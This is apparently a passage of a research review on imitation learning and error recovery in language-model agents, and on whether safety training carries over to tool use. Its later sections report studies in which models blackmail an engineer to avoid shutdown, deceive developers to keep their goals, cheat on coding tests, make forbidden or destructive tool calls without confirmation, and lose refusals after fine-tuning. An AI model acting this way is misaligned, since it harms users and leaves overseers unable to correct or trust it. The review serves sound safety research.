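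Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the student. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the student disagrees with the expert in states that the expert visits. The student has $T$ chances to make an error, and one error can spoil up to $T$ steps, which gives the factor of $T^2$.

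Errors do build up this fast in some problems. In one sequence-prediction example they cite, a student with a 0.1% error rate makes about 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if every step started from a correct history.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a student on expert trajectories, then lets the student attempt the tasks and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the student reached. It adds these answers to the training data, retrains the student and repeats the process. The bound becomes

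$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve on the states visited in all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a badly worded search, the expert can just search again, so $u$ is small and the error grows only in proportion to $T$. After a payment to the wrong account, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Xu draws a similar line between read-only queries and irreversible actions, and recommends extra checks or human confirmation before the latter.

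### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation can avoid the quadratic penalty without DAgger if it uses the log loss, the same loss as in SFT. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

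In this formula, $J$ is expected reward instead of cost, $R$ is the largest total reward a task can give, $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn. The task length $T$ doesn't appear, so if a task is scored only as pass or fail, $R$ is 1 and long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every step earns a reward, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$.

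The proof works because the student and the expert see the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the student's own attempts as on the expert's trajectories, which are the training data. The older argument estimated this chance by multiplying an average error per step by the number of steps, whereas the log loss adds up over the whole trajectory and so puts an upper limit on it directly.

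The result holds only if the student uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, halving the shortfall may take four times as many demonstrations. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that DAgger and similar methods can't do better in general.

The condition that the student can represent the expert may not hold, since developers often train a small model on a much larger one's trajectories. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it fails, next-token prediction can choose a student whose squared distance from the expert is larger than the closest available student's by a factor proportional to $T$. They prove that this limit applies to any method that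 adds up a separate loss for each step, including DAgger-style methods. It therefore remains unclear in theory whether DAgger helps a small student.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that students drift from the model they imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two software agents tuned on its trajectories 50 times each on ten tasks, and converted the history at every turn into a vector. The distance between the students' histories and Claude's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This shows that the students came to behave differently from Claude, although a different approach to a bug isn't necessarily worse.

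### Errors that cause more errors

An agent might fail on a long task because its plan is bad, because it lacks a fact it needs, or because it carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third cause with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

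Every Qwen3 and Gemma3 model tested, except the smallest in each family, got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so inherited mistakes can't explain this decline. Long contexts might reduce accuracy whatever they contain, or the model might make more errors because it can see its earlier ones. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

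Both explanations were right. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the past answers were correct, and fell further as the share of errors among them rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. Using larger models fixed only the first problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse when the history contained errors.

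One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so the model may produce one. SFT on clean demonstrations gives the model no practice at getting a sum right after its own earlier mistakes.

They tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3's thinking mode | accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on earlier errors |
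| Keeping only the most recent turns in the context | models lasted longer |
| Asking the model to recheck its earlier total | helped Gemma3 at first, but used up its context sooner; almost no effect on thinking models |
| Taking a majority vote over several answers | slight improvement |

The thinking models had been trained with RL, which rewards success instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning or referring back to their earlier answers. Either difference could explain their immunity, so we can't credit the result to RL alone. Deleting old turns worked because each total depends only on the previous one. In a real task, an agent that deleted its early turns might lose the user's instructions.

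Something similar seems to happen in ordinary agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed attempts and judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong in such tasks is subjective.

### Training on mistakes and repairs

One remedy is to include mistakes and their repairs in the demonstrations. Ordinary SFT would also teach the model to make those mistakes, so developers usually exclude the mistaken steps from the training loss.

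*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives an example from customer support. In about 5–7% of cases, the student model called the same tool again after it returned nothing, even when the software flagged the call as a repeat. The researchers took demonstrations in which a first call returned nothing and inserted two more identical calls, the last of which the software rejects. They masked the inserted calls and trained the model either to end the interaction or to continue as the teacher had.

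*SWE-Lego* (2026) trains software agents and gained more than two points by masking the steps that had caused error messages, so the agent was not trained to imitate them. Steps that caused errors while running tests or trying to reproduce a bug still count toward the loss, since a good programmer causes those errors on purpose.

Mistakes inserted into training data are easy to produce but may teach a model little about repair. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) adds a wrong call and an error message to an expert trajectory, then trains the model to make the call the expert originally made next. The model learns to continue after an error, but the inserted error causes no damage for it to undo. *ReTerm* (2026) starts from a student model's own failures on command-line tasks, has a stronger model repair them, and trains the student only on the repair.

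Models may sometimes fail to recover from an error because they haven't found it, even though they could fix it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) collected 8,577 successful repairs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model to be trained, produced 78.4% of them after receiving hints about which step was wrong and, if necessary, what evidence contradicted it. A stronger model produced the rest. This suggests that Qwen could often fix an error once the error was pointed out. But it had up to 24 attempts at each repair, so for some errors, most of its attempts may have failed.

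### Letting the student make the mistakes

Lauffer and colleagues collected repairs by having the student model start a software task and the expert model take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They discarded attempts that failed any test or in which the agent kept repeating itself, and they excluded the student's turns from the training loss. Their larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already tuned on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert.

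| Further training of the 32B student | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 complete expert trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected and 961 complete trajectories | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 complete trajectories | 40.0 |
| With corrections, but without masking the student's steps | 31.8 |
| With corrections, but without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4 |

Without masking, nearly all the benefit disappeared. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, masking made no difference, so its importance may depend on the student or the expert.

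Training only on the student's own successful attempts did little for the smaller model and made the larger one much worse. GLM-4.6 did improve when *daVinci-Agency* trained it on its own trajectories, but that project checked them against human code. Passing the tests is a weaker filter, because an agent can read the same file 20 times and still fix an easy bug. Removing such repetitive attempts, which made up only 3.6% of the samples in the 32B experiment, raised the score by 3.6 points.

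*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The student trains on the action the teacher would take at each turn, whichever model acts. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the students were post-trained Qwen3 models. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified.

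| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student attempts tasks alone and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities on those attempts. Weak students tend to go wrong early, so the teacher's feedback then covers attempts that have almost no chance of succeeding. The RL baseline is hard to compare with the other methods because it used only 293 tasks, while they used 2,338.

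SFT accounts for most of the improvement. It raised the share of tasks on which the 4B agent submitted any fix from 52% to 98%. DAgger left this share at 98%, so its extra successes came from better fixes. As SFT continued, the 4B student's choices on its own attempts first moved closer to the teacher's and then drifted away again, whereas with DAgger they stayed close. The classical theory predicts this. However, DAgger needs the teacher's answer at every turn of every attempt.

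Corrections can also go out of date. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that a model's errors change as it trains, so corrections collected beforehand fit it less and less well. The developers of Xiaomi-GUI-0, an agent that operates apps through their screens, collect new corrections in rounds (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, 2026). A teacher takes over when the agent goes wrong, and each round concentrates on the kinds of error that remain.

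### Revision in pretraining text

A base model may already have learned something about fixing mistakes from records of people revising their work. In the pull requests that *daVinci-Dev* used for mid-training, a later commit can correct an earlier one, and some include reviewers' comments. But the project's comparisons add or remove whole datasets, so the gains could come from knowledge of code as easily as from examples of revision. A better test would compare training on the full history of the same pull requests with training on only the final version of the code. Without a mask, a model trained on a faulty commit and its correction learns to write both, while masked SFT would train it only on the correction.

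### Succeeding every time

Long tasks also widen the gap between what an agent can do once and what it can do every time. Under the assumptions of the opening arithmetic, an agent that attempts a $T$-step task $k$ times has to get $kT$ steps right to succeed every time:

$$\text{pass}^k = p^{kT}$$

Succeeding five times in a row on a 50-step task is therefore as hard as succeeding once on a 250-step task. The table compares an agent that gets 99% of steps right with the same agent after it learns to repair four out of five failures.

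| 50-step task | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of steps right | 61% | 99% | 8% |
| The same, with four out of five failures repaired | 90% | almost 100% | 61% |

Learning to recover from errors barely raises an agent's pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, but it greatly raises pass^5, the chance that all five succeed. An agent that almost never succeeded five times in a row now usually does.

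Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so pass^k has to be measured. With $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ successes, the standard estimate is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, its estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or about 21%. Its estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those eight attempts include at least one success.

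RL should do more than SFT to improve consistency, as measured by pass^k, on tasks the model can already solve some of the time. SFT trains the model to copy the choices in its demonstrations, including ones that sometimes fail, whereas RL favours choices that earned a reward.

The experiments described here don't test this. Lauffer and colleagues and Li and colleagues compare training methods by the share of tasks solved, which doesn't show whether the same agent would solve them again. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task, but they compared finished models, which differ in much more than SFT. Running each of Olmo 3's published checkpoints several times on the same agent tasks would test this more directly.

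## Does safe conduct learned in chat carry over to tool use?

A more reliable agent does more damage when its task is harmful. It should therefore decline harmful requests and respect limits during ordinary tasks, for example by checking with the user before deleting a file.

Developers teach models most of their safe conduct in post-training. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, this training adds a thin layer over the base model. In an experiment that fits this view, Chen and colleagues stopped harmful answers in chat by changing only a model's final matrix. Further training should easily remove a thin layer, and the layer might not cover situations that look unlike chat. On the rival account, a model forms expectations about how an AI behaves from its pretraining text, and falls back on them wherever safety training gave it no examples.

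### Fewer refusals after harmless training

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tuned five released models that already had safety training on demonstrations of web browsing or programming that contained no harmful requests. They gave the models harmful tasks and working tools before and after this tuning. The table gives percentages.

| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
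|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

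Every model completed more harmful tasks after tuning, partly because tuning also made it a better agent. Llama's success rate on harmless web tasks, for example, rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. Before tuning, Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks and refused only 2, so it presumably tried most of the others and failed. Refusals, which are a better measure of willingness to do harm, fell in six of the eight comparisons, but by only three percentage points for GPT-4o-mini.

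The first few words of a reply seem to strongly affect whether the model refuses. Before tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", whereas the tuned model was much more likely to begin with an action. The tuned models' internal states still carried information that a request was harmful. A simple classifier reading those states detected a strong signal at words such as "hacking tools", but the signal had faded by the start of the reply.

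Hahm and colleagues' mitigation, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), supplies the opening words of the agent's reply. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. To find better openings, PING has a language model propose several. The researchers score each one by how many harmful tasks the agent refuses and how many harmless ones it completes, and the best ones guide the next round of proposals. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 1.8 points. Since a few words restore so many refusals, tuning probably made the model less likely to refuse without removing its ability to do so.

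*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found similar damage in a chat-only study of seven models. Fine-tuning on one general instruction dataset weakened refusals in all 21 training runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Datasets for a single narrow task mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Agent demonstrations may weaken refusals for the same reason as general instructions, since both show an assistant carrying out every request it receives, across many kinds of tasks.

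*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tests whether models respect limits when using shopping tools absent from training. Before SFT, four models each made between 1 and 7 destructive calls without asking for confirmation. After SFT, they each made between 6 and 64. Some of the increase may just reflect more tool use, but the habit of asking first did not carry over to the new tools in any of the model families, even though efficiency did.

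General safety tests can miss changes in how safely a model acts as an agent. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.3 70B after tuning it separately on four tool-use datasets. The model's scores on general safety tests fell by similar amounts in every case, even with harmless data, but its misconduct as an agent differed clearly between datasets.

The damage isn't inevitable, though. Plaut (2026) found that safety training can last through later training for helpfulness (*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*). Developers can also teach skill and refusal together. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several such methods, including AgentAlign, which mixes refusals of harmful agent requests with multi-step demonstrations of harmless ones. The training data in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) includes 28,705 trajectories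 in which the agent responds safely to a risk, and 50,000 harmless ones to keep it from refusing too much.

### The same request with and without tools

Even without further tuning, a model that refuses a request in chat may carry it out when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat, and another offered tools such as a function for retrieving patient records. The study used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

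| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt brought Gemma's figure down to 3% but left Qwen's at 39%. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the requests, since the versions with tools also named the tool to use.

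*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, for cases where the model refuses in words but makes the forbidden call anyway. With safety reminders in the prompt, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the adversarial runs. However, the study judged refusal by the model's last message, after all its tool calls, so an agent that opened a file, found private records and then declined to share them would count as a case. That is still a breach if the agent had no right to open the file, but the model hasn't quite contradicted itself. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks, but the models didn't attempt fewer of these calls.

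The gap looks smaller in recent frontier models, at least on a milder test. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming in or reading text. With tools, all eleven failed to refuse more often, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. The tools could only inspect the image, so any harm came from the written answer.

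Failures became more common with each extra tool call, and repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced them. The request may lose influence as the context fills up. The tools' results don't seem to be the cause, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about as many failures as a real one.

Some agents also have no obvious way to refuse a task. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark when they ran as plain tool-calling agents. Both refused over 90% once the harness included a safety-reasoning step and a "refuse" tool, with no training, but they also refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks. The models could evidently recognise the harmful requests, so their earlier failures had a lot to do with the harness.

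Safety training in plain text can carry over to tool calls, but not dependably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, cut harmful tool use by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. In other models, the same training did not clearly transfer to tool use.

The content of the chat data may matter more than its lack of tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been chat without tools. Tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct across three such scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained why the AI resisted,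 misconduct fell to about 3%.

Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, although the AI in them has no tools and faces no temptation of its own. A version with less carefully written answers reduced it only to 19%. So chat training did transfer to simulated agent work when it taught reasons for acting well. RL on harmful chat requests also worked better when tool definitions were added, even though the model never needed the tools.

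### Text about AI in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how to behave from the text about AI in their training data. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

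In the test, each model, addressed as an AI assistant, had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the scenarios in the first group of questions but not for those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
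|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and preference training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and after post-training that model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on the usual text.

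The good examples also worked when added only in the last 1% of base-model training. The misalignment rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout base-model training.

Random guessing would give 50% on these questions, so a base model at 45% shows little preference. The documents may have taught the model which answer people expect from a good AI, but giving that answer is easier than acting on it during a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools.

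*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) links pretraining more directly to whether models stop refusing harmful requests after later tuning. In its tests, which also used chat, models pretrained with safety data behaved more safely after tuning on harmless mathematics than models pretrained without it. With ordinary sampling, introducing the safety data after 20% to 60% of pretraining worked best.

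### Documents about intended behaviour before instruction tuning

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers repeated the idea on a stronger model and also tested that model as an agent. They mid-trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad set of Tice and colleagues' documents, then applied SFT and RL for reasoning. The models still differed in the expected direction on the original two-choice questions. But on agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, neither set made a significant difference on average.

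Kutasov and colleagues got a better result with different documents. Some described the constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and others were stories about AIs that live up to it. Training on a large set of these documents before SFT reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through RL.

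A difference between the two pipelines could explain the conflict. OpenAI left out all safety training after the documents to isolate their effect, while Anthropic's RL experiment trained the model to avoid harm. Documents about good conduct may do little by themselves but make later safety training generalise better. Anthropic's constitution also gives reasons for its rules, whereas OpenAI used only fictional scenarios. Both companies tested their own models, and Anthropic hasn't published its documents in full.

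In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They mid-trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version tuned with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheaper crew followed the charter 13% of the time. In chat, both versions endorsed the charter about equally.

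Those 164 examples are only 2% of the set, but they are the only ones that distinguish between the two motives, so the result is less surprising than the percentage makes it seem. It is still a warning for developers, because a large collection of agent demonstrations could easily contain a few hundred that reward cutting corners.

What the models learned from the documents also transferred poorly to rules that tuning didn't demonstrate. When tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if mid-trained on the charter and 19% if not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents had no worked examples of those two rules. None of these tests used tools.

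### A thin layer or an early disposition?

The two accounts rest on evidence about different kinds of conduct. Most of the evidence for a thin layer concerns refusing users' harmful requests, including evidence from agents with working tools, while the evidence for an early disposition mostly concerns what a model does when its own goals or survival are at stake. Tice and colleagues point out the same mismatch in their own experiment, where the documents dealt with deception and power-seeking but the post-training data dealt mainly with misuse.

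The thin-layer account explains refusals better, though models can still recognise harm after they stop refusing harmful requests. Tuning therefore disturbs the link between recognition and refusal. That link seems to depend heavily on format, much as tool skills depend on familiar tool names and harnesses.

The case that a model's own misconduct reflects a disposition formed early in training is promising but less secure. For tool use, it rests mainly on Anthropic's simulated scenarios, and OpenAI's agent tests count against it. Kutasov and colleagues did find some support for it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a scenario that gave the AI a different name, as if part of its safety training applied only to a character called Claude and the rest of its conduct came from older stories about machines.

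Later training may also produce broad good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and the improvement extended to domains outside the training. Tice and colleagues found, however, that good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of unsafe data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.
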